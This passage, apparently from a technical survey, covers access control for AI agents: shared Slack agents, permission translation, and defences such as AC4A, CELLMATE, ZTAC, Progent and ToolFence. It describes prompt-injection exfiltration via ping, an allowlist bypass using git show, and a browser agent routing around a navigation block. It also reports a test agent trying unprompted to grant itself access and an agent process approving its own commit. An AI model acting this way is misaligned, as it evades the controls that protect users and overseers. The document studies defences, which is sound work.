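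That filter works only for new databases built from newly imported files, and only if the application that calls an agent passes on the user's identity. DataRobot also keeps applying the last permissions it retrieved, even if synchronization has stopped working. A new employee may wait up to an hour for access, but during a failure a former project member could keep access until somebody notices. The company provides logs for monitoring synchronization. A stricter design would refuse to use permissions beyond a certain age, but a long outage would then make every document unavailable.

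The problem goes away if the platform releases a passage only when the original system would release it to the same user at that moment. Microsoft's "federated" connectors work this way. According to Microsoft's *Federated connectors overview*, users sign in with their own credentials, Copilot fetches data when needed, and the source system enforces all permissions. Nothing goes into an index, so no copied permission list can go stale. However, the organization loses the broad search across systems that was the reason for making a copy. It could reasonably use both approaches, indexing its handbook and fetching its salary records live.

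### Answers in a shared channel

Even a live check under the right user's identity doesn't control who reads the answer. Suppose Dana asks the reporting agent for urgent issues in a Slack channel. The agent calls the tracker with her delegated token, and the tracker returns issues from project C, which she may read. The agent then posts them in the channel, where Omar, the contractor limited to project A, also reads them. This happens because both checks correctly approved Dana's access but didn't cover the other people in the channel.

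A product can limit such a reply in several ways. In this table, no project is open to the whole company, the channel's shared account can read all four projects, and the platform adds no narrower policy of its own:

| What the reply may draw on | Projects | Who gains access |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever the person asking may read | A, B, C | Omar gains B and C |
| Whatever the channel's shared account may read | A, B, C, D | Omar gains B, C and D; Dana gains D |
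| Only what the whole company may read | None | Nobody |
| Only what everyone in the channel may read | A | Nobody |

Claude Tag, the Slack agent that Anthropic released on 23 June 2026, uses a shared account in channels. An administrator attaches an "access bundle", a set of connections and their credentials, to a channel or a workspace. Anthropic says everyone in the channel gets the same capability. In direct messages, the agent uses the user's own account and connections.

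Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* argues that having an agent act as the user stops working once many people share the agent and it draws on the tools and context of the whole workspace. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026) notes that with a shared account, nobody who uses the agent in a channel can bring their own privileges to it. If the account's bundle excludes board papers that only directors may read, a director can't accidentally have the agent post them in the channel. A shared account with a narrow bundle can therefore expose less to the channel than the director's own token would.

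With a broad bundle, channel membership acts as a permission. Tenable, a security company, quotes Anthropic's warning that a bundle on a public channel grants its access to anyone who joins. By default, anyone in a connected Slack workspace can use the agent in channels, even without a Claude account, though administrators can limit this to members of the organization or to particular roles. Someone invited to a channel can read what the agent posts and may be able to ask it for more, so they gain access in the sense that matters to the data's owner. Tenable also writes that the invitation gives them no new permissions, which is true of the permissions recorded in the target system.

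The two companies describe the credentials in a bundle differently. Anthropic says that every tool except Slack and GitHub gets a service account that an administrator has set up. Tenable says that connections such as Google Drive reuse the credential of the administrator who connected them. Both descriptions can be true if the administrator signs in with an account made for the purpose. If the administrator uses a personal account, people in the channel can reach that person's files through the agent, which is the same problem as when an agent runs on its builder's login. Anthropic has said it plans to add checks on individual users in addition to the shared account.

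Glean, which sells workplace search, has a documented rule that suits Omar's case. Its usual replies in Slack follow each reader's permissions, so two people may see different results in the same answer. An administrator can also turn on Public Mode, which posts one reply for everyone in the thread. According to Glean's *Manage permissions and security*, those replies use only content that is public or that anyone in the organization can find through Glean. They leave out private and restricted documents, and documents available only to people with a link. A user who needs more can ask for a private answer. Glean doesn't respond in channels that include people from outside the organization, and administrators can't change that.

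The rule is simple to apply because Glean doesn't have to work out who is in the channel, but it can also be too strict. In *Make Slack Option C follows with SharePoint permissions at document folder level*, a request on Glean's community site, a customer wants answers about personnel and finance policies to be available in Slack while the source documents stay restricted to the proper groups. The customer objects to pressure to open SharePoint sites more widely just to make the feature work. If an administrator does open the sites, employees gain permanent access to the documents themselves, which is much more than the one answer the rule was protecting.

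The last row of the table describes a more exact method. Cloud Security Alliance's *When AI agents serve shared workspaces, authorization must follow the audience* proposes that the platform work out which data all members of the audience may read, then give the agent a credential limited to that data. The limit applies before the agent fetches anything, so a chief executive's salary never enters the model's context if anyone in the audience lacks access to it. The method requires accurate permissions for every member and a target system that can express the limit in a credential, which many systems can't do.

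It also needs to define the audience. Tenable points out that a new channel member can read earlier messages, so an intersection computed when the agent replies on Monday doesn't account for someone who joins on Thursday. Everyone who will be able to read the reply must be allowed to read its sources. A platform can ensure this only by restricting who may join, hiding old replies from newcomers, or using only content that any future member could read anyway. Glean's rule takes the last approach for colleagues, which works as long as nobody later narrows the document's permissions.

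### Operations that grant permissions

The intersection *P* ∩ *C* ∩ *U* depends on the permissions in force when the agent makes a call, and some calls change those permissions. Suppose the reporting agent uses a service account that can manage project members, the platform's policy lets the agent add people, and Dana is allowed to add people too. A call that adds her to project D passes every check. Dana can then read project D in the tracker with or without the agent, and any later check of her permissions will show that she may read it.

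Vuppala's test agent attempted this operation within seconds of hearing about a deadline, according to the account that Biometric Update published in November 2026. The account is one anecdote, and it leaves out whether the attempt succeeded, details of the model and the number of tests. It still shows that an agent may try this without an attacker telling it to.

Vuppala recommends keeping the permission-changing credential in a separate service, but this solves the problem only if the agent can't control that service. In his example, Emily asks to view a dashboard. Her confirmation lets the agent submit one request, once, for one level of access to that dashboard. After an approver agrees, the service takes the account, dashboard and access level from the approved record and ignores any values the agent supplies for them. It also checks that Emily is still eligible and that the approver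 still has authority over the dashboard. If Emily has changed teams, the process stops for review.

The approval also has to come from a person, because an agent that can approve its own requests can in effect change permissions itself. For riskier requests, Vuppala suggests requiring something the agent can't produce, such as a passkey or a fingerprint. He also proposes a test in which the agent has the same verified user and the same urgent deadline, and tries to grant the access directly. The application should refuse, and Emily's permissions should be unchanged. Comparing her permissions before and after is a better test than looking for an error message, because an operation can return an error after taking effect.

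Finding all the operations that grant access is harder, because many of them don't have "permission" in their names. An agent can grant access by creating a sharing link or issuing an access token. It can also do so by changing an issue's visibility with the same `update_issue` tool it uses to correct a spelling mistake. In a workspace with a shared agent, inviting somebody to a channel also grants access. A policy that permits "editing" without checking which fields are changed will allow some of these operations.

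The platform's own permissions also need protection. Context grants permission to use a connector separately from permission to administer it, so an agent that can search the warehouse can't change who else may search it. *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, would let software propose changes to an agent's limits based on recorded activity. A person would review each proposal, and approved changes would apply only to future tasks, so an agent couldn't gain wider permissions partway through a task. This rule covers the platform's policy but not the tracker's membership records. Protecting both requires that the agent have no call that expands its own access or anyone else's, except by submitting a request to a service it doesn't control.

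### When a restriction breaks a safeguard

Removing an operation can also do harm if a program needs that operation to give up authority. The best-known example is a Linux flaw that became public in 2000 and affected the mail program sendmail.

Linux divides the powers of root, the administrator account that can do anything, into units called capabilities. (These are not the unforgeable tickets that Saltzer and Schroeder described.) One Linux capability, `CAP_SETUID`, lets a program freely change which user it runs as. Sendmail ran as root even when an ordinary user started it. Before doing work for that user, it gave up root by calling the `setuid` function with the user's identity.

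The kernel keeps more than one identity for a running program, including a saved one that the program can return to. If a root program has `CAP_SETUID`, `setuid` replaces all of them, and the program can't get root back. Without that capability, `setuid` changes only the current identity and leaves the saved one as root, but still reports success.

In version 2.2 of the Linux kernel, before release 2.2.16, an ordinary user could remove `CAP_SETUID` from their own processes and then start sendmail, which inherited the restriction. When sendmail called `setuid` to give up root, the call reported success, and sendmail carried on as if it had done so. An attacker could then get it to run code that switched back to the saved root identity and gain control of the machine. Removing a privilege made this attack possible, since sendmail's own code was sound on a kernel where `setuid` behaved as its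 programmers expected.

The kernel's developers fixed the inheritance fault in Linux 2.2.16. Linux 3.5, released in 2012, addressed the wider problem by adding a flag called `no_new_privs`. A process can set this flag on itself but can never clear it, and every program it starts inherits the flag. Once the flag is set, starting a program can't add privileges. If a user sets the flag and runs a program that would normally start as root, the program starts with the user's own privileges.

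Linux requires the flag before an unprivileged process may install a filter on system calls, the requests that programs make to the kernel. Otherwise, a user could write a filter that makes `setuid` report success and do nothing, start a root program under the filter, and recreate the sendmail attack. With the flag set, the user can still make the program malfunction, but the program gains no extra authority.

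The same problem can arise without an attacker. Suppose an agent normally shares a report with an outside reviewer by creating a public link and deleting it an hour later. A cautious operator then forbids all deletions because they are hard to undo. The platform's policy now permits less than before, and every call still stays within the intersection. But when the agent creates a link and later tries to delete it, the gateway blocks the deletion and the report remains public.

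The intersection result describes which operations a check permits, one call at a time, so it doesn't guarantee that a sequence of calls is safe with one of its steps missing. A restriction is safe if the program stops safely when the restricted operation fails. The operator has to test that, including the case where the failure looks like success. If the person imposing the restriction has less authority than the program, the `no_new_privs` rule is the better model, and the program should run with that person's authority or refuse to start. For the agent with the public link, a simpler remedy is to block it from creating links if it isn't allowed to delete them.

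## Turning a limit into operations the target performs

The guarantee that an added check can only reduce access depends on both checks evaluating the operation the target system performs. That operation is several steps away from the user's decision. The user states a limit in ordinary language, the platform stores it as a policy, an authorization server issues a token, and the target system receives a request with the token attached. The limit can be lost at any of these steps, even if every component works correctly.

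### One summary for Alice

In their survey of November 2026, Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The platform's policy correctly records the document and the recipient, but when the system issues a credential, it reduces the policy to a general permission to send mail. The credential is valid, so the mail service would accept any document for any recipient.

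Checking the credential more carefully would not help, because the limit is no longer in it. Either the mail service has to receive the limit and apply it, or a gateway has to enforce it before the request gets there. Zhou and Zhang state the general condition like this:

*α*(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *P* is the policy that the user approved.
- *M*(*P*) is what the system builds to implement the policy, meaning its credentials and enforcement rules.
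- ℰ(*M*(*P*)) is every effect that those controls would allow, whether or not the agent ever causes it.
- *α* translates those effects into the policy's own terms, for example from a mail request with a certain address and attachment to "send *S* to Alice".
- ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects that the policy permits, in the same terms.

The condition therefore requires the implementation to allow only effects that the policy permits. Suppose the agent could send either of two documents, *S* and a draft, to Alice or Bob. The policy permits only sending *S* to Alice. A general permission to send mail also allows the other three messages, so it fails the condition even if the agent never sends them. An implementation that blocked all mail would satisfy the condition but be useless to the user.

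A program can check the condition only if the policy and the descriptions of the tools' effects are written in a language where such comparisons always have a computable answer. Zhou and Zhang suggest Datalog, a simple logic language, or rules over finite sets of values. Such a language can express "send only to Alice" but not "send nothing that would embarrass us".

The translation *α* must also include every effect that a request could have. If an address is a mailing list, *α* must count every member. Otherwise Bob could receive the summary through a request that the checker recorded as a message to Alice. Counting someone who isn't on the list is safe, though it may block a permitted message. The agent must also have no way to bypass the controls. For a limit such as "send this once", the comparison must cover whole histories of calls.

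### Subtracting what the user has granted

Somebody who understands the target system has to write *α*. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a framework in which each application's developers do this work. They arrange the application's resources in a tree, where each branch includes everything below it. A calendar's tree might have years, then months, then days. A permission combines a place in the tree with an action, such as read, write or create. Permission to read `Year(2026)::Month(June)` covers every event that month. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` covers every January.

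When the agent makes a call, AC4A decides it as follows:

1. The application's permission function takes the call's name and arguments and returns the permissions that the call needs.
2. For each action, AC4A subtracts the first granted permission from the need, using a subtraction function that the application also supplies.
3. It subtracts the next granted permission from whatever remains, and so on.
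4. It allows the call only if nothing remains for any action.

Suppose a call reads events in June and July 2026, and the user has granted permission to read June. Subtracting June leaves July, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user that permission for July is missing. If the user grants it, the agent can try again.

After the subtraction, the remainder has to include everything that the call needs and the user hasn't granted. It can safely include more. In one of Sharma and Grossman's examples, an agent with access to the only saved game still can't list all games, because the function has no information about how many exist. Sharma and Grossman say that the method is sound as long as the subtraction never returns anything outside the original need. That condition is too weak, because a function that always returned nothing would meet it and allow every call.

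The difference affects one of their cases, a function that rounds up the time a permission covers. They say that rounding can make the result depend on the order of the permissions but leaves the method sound. But if the user grants access to the calendar from 9:00 to 9:40 and the function rounds the end time up to 10:00, the agent gains access to twenty minutes that the user didn't grant.

AC4A also cannot verify the permission function. If the function returns only January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A checks only January. The paper's sample function for a calendar chooses the action from words in the call's name. Calls with "create" or "add" in their names need create permission, those with "update" or "edit" need write permission, and all others need only read permission. A call named `delete_events` would therefore count as reading, although Sharma and Grossman define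 deletion as a kind of writing. The function is only an illustration, but a hurried developer could easily make the same mistake.

A correct mapping can still be too coarse. If a user grants write access to a calendar day so that the agent can move one meeting, the agent can also delete the day's other events, unless the application defines deletion as a separate action. As with the message to Alice, the system recorded a broader permission than the user had in mind. AC4A also cannot directly express a limit such as "check out only if the total is below $200", though its designers plan to add such comparisons.

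### The same permissions on a web page

AC4A applies the same permissions to agents that use a browser. A configuration file links parts of a page, identified by patterns called selectors, to resources and actions. In Outlook's calendar, for instance, the file links the grid of events to reading the dates on display, and the "New event" button to creating an event. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A covers any part the agent lacks permission for, and it checks again whenever the page or the permissions change.

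Because the permission applies to the resource, a user who grants access to the month of June in a calendar grants it through both the calendar's API and its web page. If the rules applied to tool arguments instead, someone would have to write the same limit for every tool.

On web pages, however, anything that matches no selector stays visible. This is practical for headings and logos, since a page may have thousands of elements. But if Microsoft changed the markup of the calendar grid, the old selector could match nothing and the agent would see the whole calendar. Sharma and Grossman wrote their Outlook file without Microsoft's involvement and warn that such third-party files are fragile. They consider writing and maintaining mappings to be AC4A's biggest practical limitation.

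The AC4A paper demonstrates AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game, where it protects the history of past games, and on a flight booking that involves Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. Once the user granted permission to read the June calendar, the agent could read it but couldn't read July or add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights but needed a further permission to book one, and another to read the credit card. The same limits applied to the browser agent, and a car-rental pop-up stayed covered because the agent had permission only for flights.

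In the API tests, the researchers created the permissions by hand and deliberately triggered the forbidden requests. The demonstrations show that the mechanism can work on real websites when the mappings are right, but they don't measure how often developers would get them right.

### Checks closer to the effect

A check on a tool call works well if the tool's name and arguments describe what will happen, as with `delete_issue`. But a browser agent's tools are clicks and keystrokes, and the same click may open a message or delete it, depending on the page. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) report in *CELLMATE* that they blocked a browser agent from navigating directly to Hacker News, and the agent instead searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result.

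Their system, CELLMATE, instead checks the HTTP requests the browser sends to a website's servers. For example, one GitLab request adds a key for signing in, regardless of how the agent reached the button. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", which links requests to named actions, and policies permit or forbid those actions. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap for GitLab by hand, covering 51 project operations. They report that CELLMATE's policies blocked the prompt injections in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7.25 to 15 per cent.

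Even an HTTP request may not contain the information needed to check a rule. For example, a user may limit an Amazon order to $50, but the total appears on the checkout page and not in the request that places the order. CELLMATE has to record the total from the page beforehand and slow the agent down so that the total doesn't go out of date. If the sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the site has only the protection it had before. CELLMATE runs as a browser extension, so requests from a shell don't pass through it.

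*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) puts the check around the MCP server's process. Many MCP servers run on the user's own machine with all the user's rights. AgentBound gives each server a manifest, similar to an Android app's declared permissions, that lists the files, network connections and secrets the server may use. In one example, a Google Maps server's code secretly replaces Google's address with an attacker's. The tool call still looks like an ordinary request for details of a place to a gateway that checks it, but AgentBound can block the connection to the undeclared address.

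Bühler and colleagues generated manifests automatically from source code and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. According to the developers who replied, 80.9 per cent needed no changes. AgentBound's checks added 0.6 milliseconds on average. However, AgentBound can't prevent misuse of the permissions a manifest grants. For example, a server that sends mail needs permission to connect to the mail service, and that permission allows a message to Bob as well as one to Alice.

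Checking names can also fail for local files and commands. Suppose a rule protects `.env`, a file that holds passwords, and the agent asks for `config.txt`, which is a symbolic link to `.env`. A check on the requested name would not trigger the rule. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) presents Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), a system for coding agents. ZTAC follows the link first and applies the rule to `.env`, which is also the name a reviewer sees if the request needs approval. When ZTAC opens the file, it compares the file's identity number with that of the file it checked, because someone could have changed the link in between.

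Allowlists that approve commands by name have the same problem, because a command's options can change what it does. One attack got past such an allowlist by running `git show`, which normally displays information, with an option that writes to a file. This overwrote git's configuration, so the next routine `git diff` ran the attacker's program. For web requests, ZTAC decides by host, port and protocol, so it can't allow access to project A while blocking project B in the same tracker.

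| Check on | Information available | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call (AC4A for programming interfaces) | The tool's name and arguments | Effects that the mapping omits |
| Browser's HTTP request (CELLMATE) | The request behind a click, and selected facts from the page | Actions missing from the sitemap; requests from outside the browser |
| Server process (AgentBound) | The files, connections and secrets the process uses | Misuse of a permitted connection |
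| Resolved object (ZTAC) | The actual file, the program with its options, or the network endpoint | Different operations at a permitted endpoint |

No row covers everything the others do, so the best place for a check depends on the limit. CELLMATE suits a rule about purchases on a shopping site, and AgentBound suits a rule that a weather tool must not read the user's files. For "only *S*, and only to Alice", the check needs the message's contents and its real recipients. These are probably easiest to get at the mail service or at a gateway that can parse the service's requests.

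### Other routes to the same operation

Suppose the platform forbids Dana's agent from calling `update_issue` in project B. The agent might still edit an issue there from a shell, using a tracker key it finds in a configuration file. It might also use a browser where Dana is signed in, or a second connector, such as a chat integration that updates issues from messages. None of these methods calls `update_issue`, so the rule doesn't apply to them.

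*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a real attack of this kind on the coding agent Claude Code. The agent asked for approval before running many shell commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not before `ping`, which tests whether a machine is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys and use `ping` to send them out. `ping` looks up a machine's name before contacting it, and that lookup carried the keys to the attacker's server.

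Commey measured how much it matters whether an agent can bypass access checks. ZTAC has a broker that checks requests and a sandbox that keeps the agent from reaching files, programs or the network in any other way. In a test with 74 scripted attacks, the broker without the sandbox stopped or held for review all but two of the attacks that went through it, but it stopped none of the ten in which the agent's process acted directly. That process read a private key, opened its own network connections and edited the store of approvals to approve its own commit. With the sandbox, none of the ten succeeded.

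The full system let 2 of the 74 attacks succeed and held 14 for review. Both successful attacks hid a secret in traffic to a permitted address. A tool allowlist alone let 66 succeed, and adding a typical command sandbox reduced that to 56. Commey wrote the attacks and tested them on a macOS prototype of the same design, so other attackers may find more gaps. Building the tests and reviewing the code exposed eight flaws in ZTAC, seven of them further mismatches between a name and an object. Commey fixed all eight before the final evaluation, but they show how hard it is to find every such mismatch, even when looking for them.

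*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows complete mediation to use several enforcement points, such as a tool gateway and a network proxy, if together they check every security-relevant action before it happens and the agent can't bypass them. The operator therefore has to list every tool, program and signed-in session that could perform an operation such as "edit an issue in project B", then remove each one or apply the limit to it. AC4A can cover the programming interface and the browser with one permission, but the operator still has to limit or remove the shell.

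Removing a route is often simpler than checking it. The operator can keep the tracker's key out of the shell, give the agent a browser with no signed-in sessions, and block network connections except through the gateway. But removing routes also makes the agent's work harder. ZTAC's agent can't read even its own project files without going through the broker. In Commey's tests, it completed 43 of 46 single operations but only 4 of 7 longer workflows.

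If the tracker's permissions can express the limit, the operator should also set it there, because every edit goes through the tracker. If the agent's account lacks permission to edit project B, an edit made with that account will fail whether it comes from the shell, the browser or a connector. An edit from a browser signed in as Dana would still succeed, because Dana has permission to edit B.

### What a tool declares about itself

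A gateway that checks effects needs information about what each tool does, and most tools provide little. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that 234 of 1,856 MCP tools (12.6 per cent) declared an output schema, the count that Millstone and colleagues cite. Shi and colleagues ranked GitHub projects by popularity and chose the servers by hand, leaving out any that generate their tool definitions while running. All 1,856 tools had a name, a description and an input schema, but only 7 per cent of the descriptions mentioned security restrictions or how to prevent misuse, and 65 per cent just stated the tool's basic function.

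MCP tools can also have annotations, such as a hint that a tool only reads or that it may destroy data. In Shi and colleagues' sample, 82 per cent of tools had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found a lower share, 58.8 per cent, among 2,766 tools on 195 working servers. Servers in that sample annotated either all of their tools or none, so a few large servers can change the percentage considerably. Neither figure should be taken as the rate across all MCP tools, and the same caution applies to the 12.6 per cent.

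Even a complete schema doesn't describe a tool's effects. The Markdownify MCP server has a tool that converts a web page to plain text. The tool's schema accurately lists the page's address as its input, but an attacker could supply an internal address to make it fetch pages that outsiders can't reach. The project then added a filter for private addresses, but a user pointed out that attackers could still get around it. An output schema would have described the converted text but not where the tool could connect.

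Shi and colleagues propose adding security guidance to such descriptions and having the model review its own calls. With these changes, only 0.13 per cent of attacks succeeded in their benchmark of 792 malicious prompts. This is a large improvement for little effort, but the tool will still fetch the internal page if the model makes the call anyway.

Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who receives the data, and what it may change. A gateway could compare that list with the policy before each call. The gateway may block useful work if the contract lists an effect the tool can't have, or allow something the user never permitted if the contract omits a real effect. When only the vendor can inspect a service's code, they suggest running trials in a sandbox, monitoring outgoing data, and marking any uncertain effects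 as uncertain.

### When a tool's behaviour changes

Suppose a mail tool starts sending a copy of every message to an outside archive. Its name, arguments and credential stay the same, and so does the policy. But the next message to Alice also discloses the summary to the archive, and the user never approved that disclosure. The set of allowed effects has grown, so the condition may no longer hold. Somebody has to decide whether the existing permission covers the archive. If it doesn't, the platform should stop the calls or ask the user for a new permission.

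The platform first has to detect the change. For a server that runs on the user's machine, AgentBound can block a connection to an address outside the manifest, which at least alerts someone to the change. But a remote service can start forwarding data without any change on the user's side. Zhou and Zhang suggest comparing code, developers' specifications and network behaviour between versions, but an operator usually can't inspect a vendor's code or internal network, and so may have to rely on the vendor to announce such changes.

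AC4A can extend an old permission to new data without the user's approval. If a calendar adds working hours below each day in its tree, every existing permission for a day covers them too. Sharma and Grossman present this as an advantage, because existing permissions continue to work. But if a user agreed to let the agent read June's events, the agent can now also read their working hours for that month. A more cautious design would leave new branches out of old permissions until the user agreed to include them.

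## Setting the limits for a task

A faithful translation of a policy is only useful if the policy suits the task. An administrator can set limits in advance with standing rules, a model can derive them from the user's request, or a person can approve operations while the agent works. Most systems combine these, and each can err in both directions:

| Source of the limit | Who can be wrong | How it permits too much | How it permits too little |
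|---|---|---|---|
| Standing rules | The administrator | Rules broad enough for every task are too broad for most | Nobody foresaw a legitimate step |
| Rules derived from the task | The model, or a user whose request was vague | The model reads the request too generously | The model leaves out a step |
| Approval during the run | The person who answers | They approve out of habit | They refuse a necessary step or don't answer |

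The standing rules for Dana's reporting agent let it read projects A, B and D and edit A. If she asks how many issues are open in A, the agent only needs to read A, but an injected instruction could use its other permissions. If she asks about a new project, the agent can't help until an administrator changes the rules. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

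### Progent's drafted policies

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) describes a system in which a model drafts the limits for each task and ordinary code enforces them. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as `allow send_slack_msg when to = alice`. As in Cedar, prohibitions take priority, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule.

The model drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read any outside data. That policy often needs to change, because the agent discovers what the task involves as it works. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the actions in an email from Alice. The email turns out to ask for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack:

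| What the agent has just learned | What the model proposes | What Progent does |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Allow a search for Alice's email | Uses this as the first policy |
| The contents of Alice's email | Also allow reading recent mail, looking up the Slack account and posting to Slack | Asks for approval |
| The user's Slack name, `alice` | Allow Slack posts only to `alice` | Applies the change |
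| An injected instruction to forward the inbox to Eve | Allow mail to Eve, if the injection fools the model | Asks for approval |

To decide whether an update needs approval, Progent compares the calls that the current policy *P* and the proposed policy *P′* allow. It applies the update automatically only if:

*calls*(*P′*) ⊆ *calls*(*P*)

Progent checks a policy update with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy allows and the current one doesn't. If it finds one, the update needs approval, even if it also removes many other permissions. Replacing one permitted recipient with another therefore counts as widening. OAuth has no general method for this comparison, but Progent can make it because both policies use the same small language of tool names and arguments.

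The set of permitted calls can therefore only shrink between approvals. This guarantee doesn't cover the first policy, which has no earlier policy to be compared with, though an operator can require a person to review it. The guarantee also doesn't stop an attacker's text from leading the model to remove permissions until the task fails, because Progent applies such updates without human approval.

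Progent's main results date from 2025, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the model drafting the policies. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of injected instructions, attacks succeeded in 39.9 per cent of cases with no defence and 1.0 per cent with Progent. In this test, Shi, He and colleagues had the system approve every widening of the policy, to imitate a careless user. The solver's warnings therefore prevented nothing, and the low rate mainly shows that the drafting model resisted the attacks. The rate was 2.5 per cent when the first policy stayed fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every widening.

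Only 6 per cent of the updates widened the policy, which suggests that a user would see few approval requests, but this figure doesn't show how many requests a typical task would produce.

Progent also applies an administrator's standing rules before the task's policy. The paper claims that the agent can then make only calls that the standing rules allow, but the procedure it describes gives a weaker guarantee. If the standing rules neither allow nor forbid a call, the task's policy decides, and it may allow the call. With *W* for the calls that the standing rules allow, *F* for those they forbid and *T* for those that the task's policy allows, the agent can make the calls in:

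(*W* ∪ *T*) − *F*

Only the prohibitions set an upper limit on the agent's permissions. A standing `allow` rule adds permissions that the task's policy can't remove, which is the same problem as in policies joined by OR. An administrator who wants to restrict an agent to four tools has to forbid all the others explicitly.

### ToolFence's contract

When Progent's model updates a policy, it reads tool results that an attacker may have written. Li, Cao and Xiao (2026), in *ToolFence*, describe a system that fixes more of the limits before any untrusted text arrives. A separate model sees only the user's request and tool descriptions that the operator has reviewed. It writes a contract that lists the permitted tools, how often the agent may use them, and where each argument's value may come from:

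- A fixed value must match the user's request or a trusted record.
- A derived value must appear in the output of a particular tool during the current session.
- A free value is one that the agent may choose, because it doesn't affect what the call is authorized to do.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill. The contract fixes the amount at $100 and requires the recipient to come from the file containing the bill. If an injected message supplies another account, the agent may propose a payment with the right tool and amount, but ToolFence refuses it because the account came from the wrong source. A list of permitted tools would have allowed this payment. However, an attacker who can edit the bill can still choose the recipient.

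If the agent needs a permission that the contract omits, another isolated model reviews the proposed call with its exact arguments. If that model approves the call, ToolFence adds the permission, and the agent has to propose the call again. ToolFence also stores the general form of approved permissions, without their values, for use in later sessions. This reduces the number of reviews, but a mistaken approval could also carry over to those sessions.

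With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, Li and colleagues report these results:

| Benchmark and attack | Attacks that succeed, no defence | Attacks that succeed, ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence → ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: injected instructions | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB: injected instructions and false memories | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
| MCPTox: malicious tool descriptions | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
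| AgentLAB: attacks spread over many steps | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The AgentDojo attacks used six standard strategies and weren't adapted to ToolFence, so the result of zero may not hold against a determined attacker. In AgentLAB, where the result is less reassuring, the attacker spreads instructions over several records so that the harmful action looks like a necessary part of the task. The reviewing model may then approve permissions that are too broad.

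Li and colleagues also removed parts of the system in tests on ASB with Llama 3.3. Without the checks on argument values, attack success rose from 5.1 to 24.0 per cent. Without the reviewer to extend the contract, attack success barely changed, but the contract permitted too little, and the agent completed only 35.8 per cent of tasks under attack, compared with 44.3 per cent for the full system and 40.1 per cent with no defence.

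In another test, five of 285 unauthorized proposals passed every check. All five came from one task, in which the user's request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. A contract derived from the request can't correct this kind of error, because it is based on no other evidence of what the user wants.

Other designs also set limits before the agent reads untrusted data. In *Authority Is Not a String*, a model predicts what a coding task needs, and the platform uses the prediction to cap the agent's permissions before any text from the repository is available. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) uses the user's request to set limits such as the recipient and amount of a transfer, because OAuth scopes are too coarse to express them. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that requests can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may include more than the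 user intended.

### The smallest grant for a plan

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases an agent's permissions on its plan instead of the request. The agent submits the calls it intends to make, and MiniScope uses the services' OAuth scopes to calculate the smallest set of permissions that covers them. It asks the user to approve any missing permissions, then checks each call.

The calculation uses integer linear programming, an optimization method, to decide which permissions to include. When the researchers asked language models to choose the smallest set instead, proprietary models reached 70 to 83 per cent optimality and open ones 20 to 34 per cent. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, confirmation rates ranged from 18 to 60 per cent, depending on the type of user. MiniScope can't distinguish between calls within an approved scope, so an injected instruction can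 still misuse a permission that the plan needs.

A task may also have no single smallest grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30 to 33 per cent of tasks built from Microsoft Graph's table, and 3.2 per cent of those built from the resources in Google's, several grants were each sufficient and minimal, but none was a subset of another. For example, two Google scopes let an agent read information about a BigQuery database project. One covers 286 methods across 10 services, including methods that change data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 methods across 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the operator worries more about changes to data or its disclosure.

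Xu generated these tasks from the tables, so the percentages don't show how often real agents face the choice. When offered a mixture of minimal and larger grants, six frontier models picked a minimal one 99.0 per cent of the time. But in 22.1 per cent of their decisions, another option was at least as good as the one they picked on all four of Xu's measures of risk. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant, which seems better than hiding the choice by showing only one answer from a solver.

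Zhou and Zhang object more broadly to starting from the agent's plan, because a different plan might need less access. Suppose Dana asks for a summary of project A. The agent could read A's open issues and summarize them on the platform, or it could export projects A, B and C to an outside analysis service. If it submits the second plan, every permission MiniScope returns may be necessary for that plan, even though the task needs far fewer.

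They propose looking first for an adequate plan that fits within the existing grant:

*π* ∈ Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) such that *A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

*g* is the user's goal, and Π<sub>*q*</sub>(*g*) is the set of plans that would achieve it with quality of at least *q*. *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires, and *G* is the set the agent currently holds. If *G* lets Dana's agent read A and B and edit A, the local summary meets the condition. The export doesn't, because it requires reading C and sending data to another service.

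If several plans fit the limits, the system should also compare how much data each exposes, what it costs and how much work it leaves for the user. If none fits, the system can ask for a specific extension, offer a more limited result or ask what the user wants.

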